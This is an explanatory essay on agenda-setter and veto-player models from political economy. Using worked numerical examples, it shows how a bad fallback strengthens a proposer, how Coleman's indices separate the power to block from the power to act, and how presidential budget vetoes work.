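# Agenda-setter models and when veto power becomes directive power

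## What separates the power to block from the power to direct?

Agenda-setter models describe decisions in which one party writes a proposal and another can accept or refuse it but cannot rewrite it. For example, a school board sends a budget to the voters, or a legislature sends a bill to a president. The second party holds a veto because it can keep things as they are by refusing. Economists and political scientists use these models to work out how much a veto benefits its holder and how much the proposer controls the outcome.

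Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) studied a public agency that puts a spending proposal to a referendum, and much later work on proposal power starts from their model. In the 1990s, the political scientist George Tsebelis began to compare political systems by their veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before policy can change. As his *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) explains, changing a law in Greece takes a vote of parliament. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two thirds of each chamber override the president.

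### Ideal points and the fallback

A line of possible outcomes from 0 to 100 is enough to show how these models work. For example, 0 might stand for no spending on the local school and 100 for the largest budget anyone has in mind. Each person has an ideal point, the outcome they like best. Preferences are single-peaked when a person likes outcomes less and less as they move away from that point in either direction. A voter whose ideal point is 40 then prefers 50 to 60, and 30 to 20.

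Single-peakedness does not determine how this voter ranks 20 against 55, because they lie on opposite sides of the peak. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that equal distances from the peak are equally bad, so the voter who wants 40 is indifferent between 20 and 60.

Romer and Rosenthal derive single-peaked preferences from more basic assumptions. Their voters care about private consumption and a public good funded by taxes, so more of one means less of the other. Under standard assumptions about tastes and taxes, each voter has one level of spending beyond which the extra tax is no longer worth it. Romer and Rosenthal thought single-peaked preferences were likely in school finance where there are few private and church schools. A parent with such an alternative might have two peaks, liking a very good public school best, a very cheap one second because it leaves money for private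 fees, and a middling one least.

The other ingredient is the fallback, which is the outcome if no proposal is accepted. The literature also calls it the status quo, the reversion point, the default or the disagreement point. Last year's budget and a budget of zero are common fallbacks. A veto holder who thinks clearly compares a proposal with the fallback rather than with their ideal point, because refusing the proposal brings the fallback.

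The acceptance set consists of all the outcomes that a veto holder likes at least as much as the fallback. If a voter holds the veto and wants 40, a fallback of 20 gives an acceptance set that runs from 20 to 60. With a fallback of 35, the set shrinks to 35 to 45, and with a fallback of 40 it contains only 40. The end points count as acceptable because Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, a choice they describe as arbitrary and unimportant.

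### The middle voter and the missing rival proposal

The economist Duncan Black published the best-known result about voting on a line, the median-voter theorem, in 1948. As Vlek sets out in *Duncan Black*, Black imagined a committee that puts each motion against every other and adopts the one, if any, that wins a simple majority against each of the rest. When preferences are single-peaked, the middle voter's ideal point is such a motion.

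If three members want 10, 40 and 70, a proposal of 55 loses to 40 because the members who want 10 and 40 both vote for 40. A proposal of 30 also loses, because the members who want 40 and 70 vote for 40. The same is true of any other rival to 40, since the middle member and the member on the opposite side of 40 from the rival form a majority against it. With open competition between proposals, majority voting therefore settles on 40.

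Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the result does not carry over to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. They give conditions under which the average voter's favourite outcome cannot be beaten in such elections, but only if a challenger needs 64 percent of the vote to win.

Romer and Rosenthal raised a different objection, which applies even when the options lie on a line. The theorem depends on somebody putting 40 to the vote. Economists usually justified this by imagining two candidates for office, each of whom does best by promising what the middle voter wants. But in many decisions about public spending, a bureau or committee writes one budget and the voters accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal had this kind of vote in mind, and they cite a count of twenty-two American states that required referendums on local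 school taxes and budgets. Because nobody offers a competing budget, the middle voter cannot "hold out" until the ideal one appears.

Suppose the fallback is 20 and the only proposal is 55. The member who wants 40 is 15 away from the proposal and 20 away from the fallback, so he votes yes. The member who wants 70 also votes yes, and 55 passes by two votes to one. A motion for 40 would have beaten 55, but no one could propose it. Such a proposal is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which voters can accept or refuse but not amend.

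How far the proposer can push depends on the fallback, and Romer and Rosenthal's main results concern that dependence. They use a much simplified model in which everyone votes, and each voter decides once, independently of the others. The proposer, whom they call the setter, knows what every voter wants and seeks the largest budget that will pass. Their typical setter is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools.

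### Refusing, proposing, excluding and choosing the fallback

Someone can dominate a decision of this kind by refusing a proposal, writing the proposal, preventing others from writing a competing one, or choosing what happens if no proposal passes. Everyday talk about "having a say" or "controlling the agenda" tends not to distinguish these powers.

The power to refuse protects its holder only against outcomes worse than the fallback. The voter who wants 40 and faces a fallback of 20 can turn down an offer of 65, but the result is then 20, not 40. According to the textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013), the number of veto players and their preferences indicate how likely policy is to change, but a more specific forecast of the new policy requires knowing who makes the proposal and who reacts to it.

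Proposing here means fixing the text on which the others vote, which is different from getting a subject discussed. Tsebelis uses the Clinton administration's health-care plan to show that a president can set the topic without having the power to propose. The White House drafted the plan and drew plenty of public attention to it, but the draft then went to several congressional committees, which contemplated so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed. On his account, Congress is the agenda setter in American legislation because it can alter a bill at will and then present the president with the finished text.

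The right to propose is worth much less when everyone else has it too. If the setter proposes 55 and any voter can propose 40 instead, Black's argument applies again and 40 wins. The setter's advantage therefore depends on excluding rivals, which Romer and Rosenthal describe with a term from the economics of monopoly, "barriers to entry". The barrier may be legal, as when only the school board may put a budget on the ballot, or it may be cost. Romer and Rosenthal thought their model suited California-style popular initiatives, where citizens can put measures to a vote but generating a new alternative is expensive.

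The power to exclude proposals is weaker without the right to make them. A committee chair who can bury any bill but cannot write one can only keep the fallback in place or let through someone else's bill if it seems better. In effect, the chair has a veto before the vote instead of after it.

In the basic setter model, neither the voters nor the setter holds the remaining power, which is choosing the fallback. The voters can refuse, the setter proposes without rivals, and the law fixes the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal say explicitly that the setter does not control it. Changing the fallback changes what voters will accept, even though they keep the right to refuse. A voter who wants 40 and has a fallback of 35 accepts nothing above 45. If the fallback drops to 0, the same voter accepts anything up to 80.

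### Coleman's measures of preventing and initiating

The sociologist James Coleman had earlier found a way to measure the difference between the power to block and the power to act from the voting rule alone. He set out the analysis in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and later writers cite the version published in 1971. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting* (Leech 2002) restates the formulas.

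The method starts from a list of every possible combination of yes votes. A committee of *n* members has 2ⁿ of them, counting the one in which nobody votes yes. Call a combination winning if the rule lets it pass the motion, and let *w* be the number of winning combinations. A member has a swing wherever adding his or her yes turns a losing combination into a winning one. If *s* is the number of a member's swings, then:

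- power to prevent action = *s* / *w*
- power to initiate action = *s* / (2ⁿ − *w*)

The power to prevent is the share of winning combinations that would fail if a given member changed sides. The power to initiate is the share of losing combinations that would succeed if that member joined. Coleman gives every combination equal weight. Leech defends this as a description of members' rights rather than their behaviour, since each member is free to vote either way, whatever he or she is likely to do.

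A committee of three members, A, B and C, has eight possible combinations of yes votes. Under majority rule, four of them pass a motion (AB, AC, BC and ABC) and four fail. A is decisive in AB and AC, but not in ABC, since B and C would win without A. A's power to prevent is these two swings divided by the four passing combinations, and A's power to initiate is the same two swings divided by the four failing ones, so both equal one half. Under unanimity, only ABC passes and the other seven combinations fail. A then has one swing, which gives a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/7.

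The same count works for other rules, including one under which a chair and at least one other member must agree:

| Rule in a committee of three | Whose power | Winning combinations | Swings | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | any member | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | any member | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Chair plus at least one other | the chair | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 |
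| Any one member can act alone | any member | 7 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| One member decides everything | that member | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Coleman used the fire alarm as his example of a rule under which anyone can act alone, since every member can set it off and hardly any member can stop it from ringing. The chair's row illustrates Leech's point about the International Monetary Fund, whose voting system guarantees the United States a veto over certain important decisions. A member who can block everything has a power to prevent of 1, but is a dictator only if their power to initiate is also 1.

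The two measures have the same numerator, so they are equal whenever exactly half of the combinations pass, as they do under majority rule in a committee of three. For this reason, *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) applies them only to the presidential election, where the threshold was 60 percent. Vetoes also make it harder for the group as a whole to act. Coleman measured a group's power to act by the share of all combinations that pass, which in the committee of three falls from one half under majority rule to one eighth under unanimity. He found that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council left it almost unable to act, and that enlarging the Council reduced its power further.

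Despite its name, Coleman's power to initiate is not the power to propose. He had in mind collective actions, such as passing a law, whose consequences are fixed in advance and that members cannot bargain over. His formula takes the motion as given and counts whose votes carry it. Suppose the committee of three decides by unanimity and only A may write motions. A can then choose among all the outcomes that B and C would accept, while B and C can only answer yes or no. Yet all three still score 1 for the power to prevent action and 1/7 for the power to initiate it. The scores would also stay the same if the fallback moved from 35 to 0, because it does not enter the calculation. Coleman himself regarded the analysis of formal rules as a useful input to predictions of behaviour, but not as a basis for them.

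Directive power is the ability to bring about an outcome one has chosen, rather than only to prevent outcomes one dislikes. A member who decides everything has it by rule. A proposer who needs someone else's consent does not, but may still get most of what they want if the other person has no rival proposal to accept and the fallback, the outcome if they refuse, is bad enough for them. This raises the question of which combination of refusing, proposing, excluding rival proposals and choosing the fallback amounts to directive power. It also raises the question of whether an AI system could hold such power when it drafts the options and people keep the right to say no.

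## How does a bad fallback help the one who makes the proposal?

In the setter model, the worse the fallback is for the party who can refuse, the more the proposer can ask for, until it can get everything it wants.

Suppose a school board wants a budget of 100 and needs the consent of a single voter, who wants 40. The board makes the only offer, knows what the voter wants and cannot change the fallback.

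### Working backwards from the voter's answer

The board can find its best offer by starting from the voter's answer, a method that game theorists call backward induction. Let *v* be the veto holder's ideal point, *s* the proposer's ideal point and *r* the fallback, with *s* above *v*. The veto holder's acceptance set runs from *r* to the point equally far from *v* on the other side, which is 2*v* − *r*. The proposer picks the point in this set that it likes best, and the outcome depends on where the fallback lies:

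- If *r* lies between *v* and *s*, nothing changes and the outcome is *r*.
- If *r* lies above *s*, the outcome is *s*.
- If *r* lies below *v*, the outcome is the smaller of *s* and 2*v* − *r*.

In *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, Cameron and McCarty (2004) derive the same rule for a Congress that sends bills to a president, with an extra term for the possibility that Congress overrides a veto.

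If the fallback is 60, the voter accepts anything from 20 to 60. The budget stays at 60 because the voter would refuse anything higher and the board, which wants more, will not propose the lower budget the voter would like.

The fallback can be above *s* only if the board wants less than 100. A board that wants 70 and has a fallback of 90 proposes 70, and the voter accepts because 70 is closer than 90 to the voter's ideal of 40.

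When the fallback is below what the voter wants, each unit taken off it lets the board pass a budget one unit larger. With a fallback of 30, the voter accepts anything up to 50, so a board that wants 100 proposes 50. With a fallback of 20 it proposes 60, with 10 it proposes 70, and with 0 it proposes 80.

In all four cases the voter ends up exactly as far from 40 as the fallback would have left them. With a fallback of 0, they approve a budget of 80, which they like no better than no budget. The board gets the whole benefit of reaching an agreement.

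Still, the board does not get its 100. Because the fallback cannot be lower than 0, no fallback below 40 leads this voter to accept more than 80. Lupia's (2004) teaching slides, *A bridge from extensive form games to spatial models*, present the model as a test of the idea that agenda control means unlimited power.

The fallback has this effect even though it never comes about. The board knows what the voter will accept and offers nothing else, so the voter never refuses. Cameron and McCarty warn that a president who never uses the veto may still be pulling legislation towards what he wants, because Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind. For the same reason, a long record of approved budgets does not show that voters were happy with them.

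The exact figures assume that the voter finds equal distances from 40 equally bad. If the voter minded overspending twice as much as underspending, then with a fallback of 20 they would accept at most 50 instead of 60. Under either assumption, making the fallback worse can add to the acceptance set but never shrink it, because, as Romer and Rosenthal prove, a voter who prefers an offer to some fallback also prefers it to any worse fallback. The result also hardly changes if an indifferent voter flips a coin, as Lupia assumes, because the board can then offer slightly less than 60 and be sure the voter will accept.

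### When the proposer gets exactly what it wants

Suppose the board wants 70 instead of 100. With a fallback of 20, it still gets only 60, because the voter refuses anything higher. With a fallback of 10, the voter accepts anything up to 70, so the board gets the budget it wants. With a fallback of 0, the voter would accept 80, but the board still proposes 70.

| Fallback | Outcome if the board wants 100 | Outcome if the board wants 70 |
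|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 |
| 0 | 80 | 70 |

The proposer gets its ideal point when the fallback is at least as far from *v* as *s* is. For a fallback below *v*, this means that *r* is at most 2*v* − *s*. A board that wants 70 is 30 away from the voter, so it needs a fallback of 10 or less. A board that wants 50 needs a fallback of 30 or less, and a board that wants 80 needs a fallback of 0. A board that wants 100 would need a fallback of −20, which does not exist on this line.

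The same threshold applies above *v*. A fallback of 90 is 50 away from the voter's ideal point, while 70 is only 30 away, so the board that wants 70 gets it. Both boards do worst when the fallback is 40, the voter's ideal point, because then the voter has no reason to accept anything else.

Once the fallback passes the threshold, the proposer has directive power, at least over this one decision. The voter can still refuse, but the outcome is the same as if the board decided alone. The voter still gains from the agreement. With a fallback of 0, the board's proposal of 70 is 30 away from the voter's preferred outcome of 40, while the fallback is 40 away. The voter would also accept a proposal somewhat above 70, but the board prefers 70.

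The threshold also depends on how much the two sides disagree. The further apart their aims are, the worse the fallback must be for the veto holder to accept the proposer's preferred outcome. If they want nearly the same thing, a slightly bad fallback is enough, and the veto holder loses little.

### A fallback that is simply harmful

So far the fallback has been a budget, which cannot fall below zero. But a refusal may have consequences that the size of a budget doesn't describe. For example, the school might close for a year, or the district might lose a grant that depends on passing a budget. Romer and Rosenthal allow for such cases by describing a fallback in terms of how well off it leaves each voter. They note that it may involve different taxes or outside funding from the proposals.

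We can measure the harm of such a fallback by *D*, the distance from *v* at which an outcome on the line would be just as bad for the veto holder. If the voter who wants 40 would dislike a closed school exactly as much as a budget of 70, then *D* is 30. The voter accepts anything up to *v* + *D*, and the outcome is the smaller of *s* and *v* + *D*.

With *D* at 30, the board that wants 100 gets 70. With *D* at 60, it gets 100, which no fallback between 0 and 40 could achieve. It still gets 100 if *D* rises to 90, because once *D* reaches *s* − *v*, making the fallback worse for the veto holder doesn't help the proposer.

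This formula also covers a fallback on the line, because *D* is then the distance between *v* and *r*. A fallback of 20 gives a *D* of 20 and an outcome of 60, as before, and so does a fallback of 60.

The formula assumes that the board prefers *v* + *D* to the fallback. Otherwise it would make no offer the voter would accept. If the assumption holds, it doesn't matter how much the fallback would hurt the board. The board might dread a closed school far more than the voter does and still get 100, because the voter can only accept or reject the one offer and so can't use that fear.

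### The budget-maximising setter

Romer and Rosenthal began with a setter who wants the largest possible budget. Rosenthal (1990) recalls in *The Setter Model* that this was inspired by the work of the economist William Niskanen, who had described government bureaus as budget-maximisers. Romer and Rosenthal accepted that neither public spirit nor self-interest necessarily leads an official to maximise the budget literally, but they kept the assumption because it shows the setter's role most clearly.

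Romer and Rosenthal argued that an elected school board may act like a bureau, even though a board that asks for too much could lose the next election. Running for the board takes time and money, so perhaps only people who care a great deal about schools will do it. Romer and Rosenthal also considered a setter with an ideal point, the group that wants to spend the most. If this group can pass a budget above its ideal point, it can also pass its ideal point, so it proposes no more than that. The outcome in the formula therefore never exceeds *s*.

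With many voters and majority rule, the setter needs the votes of half of them. If every voter judges budgets only by their distance from the one he or she prefers, and the fallback is a budget on the line, the middle voter takes the place of the single veto holder. Voters who want more than the middle voter will also accept any increase that the middle voter accepts, so it has a majority. Romer and Rosenthal's two main propositions do not depend on the assumption about distance, and they concern different kinds of fallback.

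Proposition 1 compares two fallbacks, one of which is better for at least one voter and worse for none. If the setter can improve on both, the largest budget that passes against the better fallback is no larger than the largest that passes against the worse one. This is because anyone who votes for a proposal against the better fallback would also vote for it against the worse one. Every proposal that passes against the better fallback therefore passes against the worse one, and larger ones may pass too. The argument depends on how voters value the fallbacks, not on how much spending each contains.

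Proposition 2 covers the case this leaves open, where the fallback is a budget such as last year's, so cutting it pleases some voters and hurts others. As long as the fallback is below the middle voter's ideal point and would be funded by the same taxes as the proposal, lowering it never reduces the budget that the setter can pass.

In the committee whose members want 10, 40 and 70, a fallback of 20 lets the setter pass 60 with the votes of the members who want 40 and 70. If the fallback drops to 5, the member who wants 10 is better off, since 5 is closer to 10 than 20 is, but that member was already voting no. The member who wants 40 is worse off and now accepts anything up to 75. The member who wants 70 is glad to agree to 75, so the setter passes it.

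More generally, lowering the fallback cannot lose the setter any votes. A voter who prefers a higher proposal to the old fallback must like the new, lower fallback even less, because otherwise their preferences would have two peaks, one on each side of the old fallback. If the fallback is at or above the middle voter's ideal point, a majority opposes any increase, and a budget-maximising setter can do no better than keep the fallback.

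Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that most voters may be better off if the board can levy some taxes without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If the board needs approval for every dollar, the fallback is 0 and the voter who wants 40 ends up with 80. If the board may raise 30 on its own authority, the fallback is 30 and the voter ends up with 50, which is much closer to what they want. Oregon later gave its school districts a guaranteed minimum of this kind, and Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that it sharply limited the setter's threat.

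The benefit depends on the amount the law sets. If the board could raise 90 on its own authority, the voter would get 90, which is worse for the voter than 80.

### The three-voter bridge

Romer and Rosenthal's main example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and spend as much as possible. A special tax would pay for the new bridge, and building it means destroying the old one. If the voters refuse, they keep the old bridge, so its condition determines how bad a refusal would be for them.

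There are three voters, and two of them must agree. Romer and Rosenthal draw their preferences as curves without giving figures, but invented figures can show the same effects. Suppose that A wants to spend 30 on the new bridge, B wants to spend 40, and C wants to spend 60. They also differ in how much they mind getting the wrong amount, with A minding least and C minding most. The worse the old bridge, the wider the range of budgets that each of them accepts:

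| Condition of the old bridge | A accepts | B accepts | C accepts | Largest budget that passes | Voter who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 to 38 | 36 to 44 | 58 to 62 | 38 | A |
| Poor | 0 to 90 | 10 to 70 | 45 to 75 | 75 | C |
| Dangerous | 0 to 100 | 0 to 90 | 35 to 85 | 90 | B |

As in the simple model, a worse fallback leads to a larger budget. If the old bridge were even better than "good", no two of the ranges would overlap and the department could not pass anything.

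The voter whose consent matters changes with the condition of the bridge. B has the middle ideal point, but B's limit determines the budget only when the bridge is dangerous. When it is poor, the department can ignore B and pass 75 with the votes of A and C. In Romer and Rosenthal's diagram, the decisive voter changes four times as the old bridge improves. They concluded that Niskanen and others were wrong to assume that the middle group generally has a special role. A proposer needs enough votes from whoever will accept the largest budget, and those voters need not be in the middle.

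Voters can also pass a budget that all of them think is too large. When the old bridge is poor, A and C approve 75, but everyone would prefer 60, including C, who wants to spend the most. The vote is still rational, because 60 is not on the ballot and the alternative to 75 is a poor bridge. If C, rather than the department, controlled the agenda, C would propose 60 and it would pass.

Romer and Rosenthal contrast this with standard cost-benefit analysis. Once a new bridge is worth building, its best size should not depend on how good the old one was, since the old one will be gone whatever size is built. But under agenda control, a town with a dangerous bridge gets a more expensive new one than a town with a merely poor bridge, even if their needs are the same.

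The example also shows an advantage of letting one party control the agenda. Suppose the old bridge is good and anyone can make proposals. A budget of 40 loses to the old bridge, because A and C both prefer to keep it. A budget of 37 beats the old bridge with the votes of A and B. But 40 beats 37 with the votes of B and C, which completes a cycle. Black's theorem does not rule this out, because the old bridge is not a point on the line of new budgets. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a single setter avoids such cycles and always produces a decision. Here the decision is 38, close to what A and B want. With a worse bridge, the same control over the agenda hurts the voters far more.

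### The assumptions behind the result

Rosenthal later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". For example, voters in the model do not trade votes or form coalitions. The other important assumptions are about what the setter can do and what it knows.

The voters vote only once, so they cannot reject a budget of 80 in the hope that the board will come back with 60. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) also covers a series of elections and uncertain turnout. Further votes do not necessarily help the voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes conditions under which a setter who can make successive proposals gets her favourite outcome from any starting point.

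In the original model, the setter knows exactly what the voters want. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) lists this as a defining assumption, together with the single offer. Suppose instead that the board cannot tell whether the voter wants 30 or 40, and the fallback is 10. A voter who wants 30 accepts up to 50, and one who wants 40 accepts up to 70. If the board proposes 70, the voter may reject it, leaving the board with 10. If it proposes 50, it may get 20 less than the voter would have accepted.

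This uncertainty can remove most of the proposer's advantage. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) models a proposer who does not know *v* and can offer a menu instead of a single proposal. Under some conditions, the proposer does best by letting the veto holder choose anything between the fallback and *s*. The veto holder then often gets exactly what they want. The proposer's power in the basic model therefore comes partly from knowing what the veto holder will accept.

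The model assumes that voters know what the proposal would mean for them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies people who may be unable to judge a proposal and who suspect that the proposer picked it for selfish reasons. They may refuse even offers that would benefit them, so a bad fallback does not guarantee that they will accept.

No one else can make a proposal. In the simple model, a rival motion for 40 would beat the board's 80 whatever the fallback.

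Finally, in this model the setter cannot change the fallback. This matters because, under the formula, a setter who could make the fallback worse would gain from doing so until it reached the threshold.

### Why zero-base budgeting can strengthen agencies

Romer and Rosenthal applied their result to zero-base budgeting, a reform popular in the 1970s that requires an agency to justify its whole budget instead of only the increase over last year. In February 1976, Senator Edmund Muskie introduced a bill to review federal programmes in this way at least every five years. According to the Congressional Record's *Government Economy and Spending Reform Act of 1976* (1976), he hoped to make the government more disciplined with taxpayers' money.

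Most critics agreed with the goal but worried about the amount of work. They also disliked the idea of leaving national defence or the federal courts without a budget during a review. Romer and Rosenthal, by contrast, warned that reform may lead to larger budgets if it lowers the fallback to zero and agencies still write the proposals.

Suppose a legislature wants to spend 40 on a programme that received 35 last year. If last year's budget continues when there is no agreement, an agency that controls the proposal can get at most 45. If funding stops instead, it can get 80. The agency might therefore welcome a rule that seems to threaten it. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that its motto could be *reculer pour mieux sauter* (step back to jump further).

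The argument works best for programmes that a majority would never allow to end. If legislators are willing to let a programme end, zero funding is not a bad fallback for them, and the agency has little to threaten them with. Zero-base review could then eliminate outdated programmes, as its supporters wanted. Romer and Rosenthal were most worried about essential services at times when congressional committees are too busy to examine each budget carefully. A committee with time to write its own version does not face a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

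It also matters whether a reform really changes the fallback. The Heritage Foundation's *Sunset Proposals* describes "sunset" review, under which a programme ends automatically unless its agency can justify it, so the legal fallback is zero. Muskie's bill combined sunset review with zero-base review, but it died in committee, and he introduced a more flexible version in the next Congress.

President Carter brought zero-base budgeting to the federal government in 1977. Agencies had to prepare packages showing what they could achieve at several levels of funding (Congressional Research Service 2005). If budget reviewers can choose among these packages, the agency no longer has a monopoly over the proposal, although it still decides what goes into each package. Requiring an agency to justify every dollar also does not by itself mean that the agency gets nothing if the parties fail to agree.

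Romer and Rosenthal advised keeping the fallback for important public services above zero for as long as agencies control the proposals. They thought this would limit budgets more effectively than making every programme start again from nothing. They acknowledged that this advice went beyond their formal model, and they offered no data on federal agencies.

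## What can a veto holder obtain without the right to propose?

In the setter model, one party can refuse a proposal, but most laws need the consent of several. Tsebelis built his veto-player theory to work out how their vetoes combine. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) compared countries by their capacity to change policy. A veto player may get its role from a constitution, as a president or an upper chamber does, or from a coalition government's dependence on its votes, as a member party does.

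### How several vetoes combine

When several parties must agree, a proposal can replace the fallback only if each of them accepts it. The winset is the set of outcomes they all prefer to the fallback. Suppose the fallback budget is 20 and the school board, which wants 100, needs the consent of two veto holders who want 40 and 55. The first accepts any budget from 20 to 60, and the second accepts any budget from 20 to 90. The winset is therefore the budgets between 20 and 60, and the board can get 60, the highest budget that both veto holders will accept.

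If another veto holder wants 30 and accepts nothing above 40, the winset shrinks to the budgets between 20 and 40, and the board gets 40. An additional veto holder can remove outcomes from the winset but never add any, because the others must still agree. If the new veto holder wanted 10 instead, the winset would be empty, because that person would accept only cuts and the others only increases. The budget would then stay at 20 whatever the board proposed.

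The extra veto also changes who benefits. With a budget of 60, the veto holder who wants 40 is no better off than with the fallback of 20. Once the person who wants 30 also has a veto, the budget is 40, which is what the first veto holder wanted. The second veto holder gains nothing over the fallback, because 20 and 40 are equally far from 30. A veto can therefore be worth more to someone whose preferred budget lies between the holder's and the proposer's than to the holder.

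Moving veto holders further apart, like adding one, can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. If the fallback is 70, veto holders who want 40 and 55 both prefer anything between 40 and 70 to the fallback. If the second one wants 90 instead, they cannot agree on any change. With a fallback of 20, however, moving the second one from 55 to 90 makes no difference, because the one who wants 40 already limits the winset to policies between 20 and 60.

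A body that decides by majority counts as one veto holder, and none of its members has a veto. Tsebelis points out that this changes once some of them form a lasting coalition. Suppose five equally large parties want budgets of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the fallback is 20. If any three parties can pass a budget, anything between 20 and 80 can replace the fallback, because the parties that want 50, 70 and 90 all prefer it to 20. But if the parties that want 30, 50 and 70 govern together and act only when all three agree, only a budget between 20 and 40 can replace the fallback, because the party that wants 30 prefers 20 to anything above 40.

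Tsebelis treats the size of the winset as a rough measure of how much a political system can change. He calls resistance to change "policy stability" and does not consider it good or bad in itself, since people who like the existing policy will welcome it. His example of a system becoming easier to change is the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987. Before then, European governments in the Council of Ministers decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. The Act introduced qualified majority voting, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The voting rule may not be the only cause, because governments that agreed to give up their vetoes for this purpose presumably also wanted the market.

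### When an extra veto makes no difference

In the example with veto holders at 40 and 55, the one who wants 55 could lose their veto without changing the outcome. Tsebelis calls such a veto holder absorbed. On a line, this happens to anyone whose ideal point lies between those of two other veto holders, wherever the fallback is. The board, which wants 100, counts as a veto holder because nothing can pass unless the board proposes it, so 55 lies between two other veto holders. When the person who wants 30 joins, the veto at 40 becomes redundant too.

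This is because each person prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. If the fallback is 20 and the proposal is 50, everyone whose ideal point is above the halfway point, 35, prefers the proposal. So if the people who want 40 and 100 both prefer a proposal to the fallback, everyone in between does too. Tsebelis proves the same result for policies that differ in several dimensions, where the other veto holders absorb any veto holder whose ideal point lies inside the area that their ideal points enclose. His proof, like the examples here, assumes that people care only about a policy's distance from their ideal point.

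Counting formal vetoes can mislead. In France, the president must sign government ordinances, but this requirement is no obstacle when the president and the parliamentary majority want the same things. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority could choose a different procedure, so it introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

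A referendum can bypass vetoes in a similar way. If a president can put a question to the people and their answer overrides existing law, he needs the voters' consent but not the legislature's. Tsebelis notes that even the threat of a referendum may be enough. But voters can still refuse, as they did in Charles de Gaulle's 1969 referendum.

### The same vetoes with a different proposer

The winset shows which changes are possible but not which will happen. Tsebelis illustrates this with two veto holders, A and B, whose ideal points are on a plane. Each accepts the outcomes inside a circle around their ideal point, and the winset is the area where the circles overlap. If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the outcome is P(A), the point A likes best among those B accepts. If B makes the offer, the outcome is P(B), the corresponding point for B.

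Suppose a voter wants 40 on the line, a board wants 100, and the fallback is 20 if they don't agree. Both would accept any outcome from 20 to 60, which is the winset. If the board proposes, the outcome is 60. If the voter proposes, it is 40, which the board accepts because it prefers 40 to 20. The voter has the same veto in both cases, but gaining the right to propose moves the outcome from 60 to 40.

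A voter who already holds a veto gains more from the right to propose when the fallback is worse. If the fallback fell from 35 to 0, the voter would still propose 40, but the board's proposal would rise from 45 to 80.

In Tsebelis's deliberately simplified account of two former European Union legislative procedures, the European Parliament made the last offer to the Council of Ministers under one, and the Council made the last offer to the Parliament under the other. He expected laws passed under each procedure to be closer to what the body making the last offer wanted. Other scholars disputed his account of the procedures.

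Tsebelis also argues that the usual names for political systems are misleading, because in a presidential system the legislature writes the bills and the president responds, while in a parliamentary system the government usually writes them and parliament responds. He sees presidents' repeated requests for a line-item veto as a sign of weakness. A president who could already shape legislation would have less need for the power to strike out parts of a bill.

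### Why a president can hold spending down but not push it up

American budgets can be used to test what a veto achieves without the right to propose. Each year, Congress passes bills that set how much many federal agencies may spend, and the president can sign or veto these bills but cannot rewrite them. Kiewiet and McCubbins argued in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* (1988) that this veto helps presidents who want to spend less than Congress but not those who want to spend more.

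Suppose the fallback budget is 50 and Congress wants 80. A president who wants 60 prefers 50 to anything above 70, so Congress passes 70. A president who wants 100 also dislikes 80, but a veto would bring 50, which is even further from 100, so Congress can pass 80 as if this president had no veto.

| President's ideal point | What the president accepts | Resulting budget | Change due to the veto |
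|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | only 50 | 50 | −30 |
| 55 | 50 to 60 | 60 | −20 |
| 60 | 50 to 70 | 70 | −10 |
| 65 | 50 to 80 | 80 | none |
| 75 | 50 to 100 | 80 | none |
| 100 | 50 or more | 80 | none |

When Congress wants 80 and the fallback is 50, the veto gives the president influence only if the president wants less than 65, the midpoint. A president who wants 75 has no influence, despite wanting less than Congress, because a veto would leave 50, which is much further from 75 than 80 is.

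Congress can also override a veto if two thirds of each chamber agree. Suppose that an override depends on a member who wants 62 and would accept up to 74 to avoid the fallback of 50. Congress can then pass 74, even though the president, who wants 60, would accept at most 70. The veto still reduces the budget, but by 6 instead of 10.

The asymmetry depends on the fallback being lower than what Congress wants. Federal farm price supports are an exception, because without new legislation they return to the much higher levels of a 1938 law. If the fallback is 100 and Congress wants 60, a president who wants 90 refuses anything below 80, and Congress has to pass 80. A president who wants 40 cannot get less than 60. Here the veto pushes spending up and helps only presidents who want more than Congress.

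For most agencies, the legal fallback was no funding, but Congress usually passed a temporary measure called a continuing resolution. The political scientist Richard Fenno had found that these measures generally let agencies spend at last year's rate or at the lowest rate that either chamber had approved for the new year. Kiewiet and McCubbins saw this custom as insurance for the president and ordinary members of Congress, because with a fallback of zero, the committee that wrote the budget could have demanded much more from them. The custom also kept agencies from hiring staff they might have to dismiss once the final budget passed.

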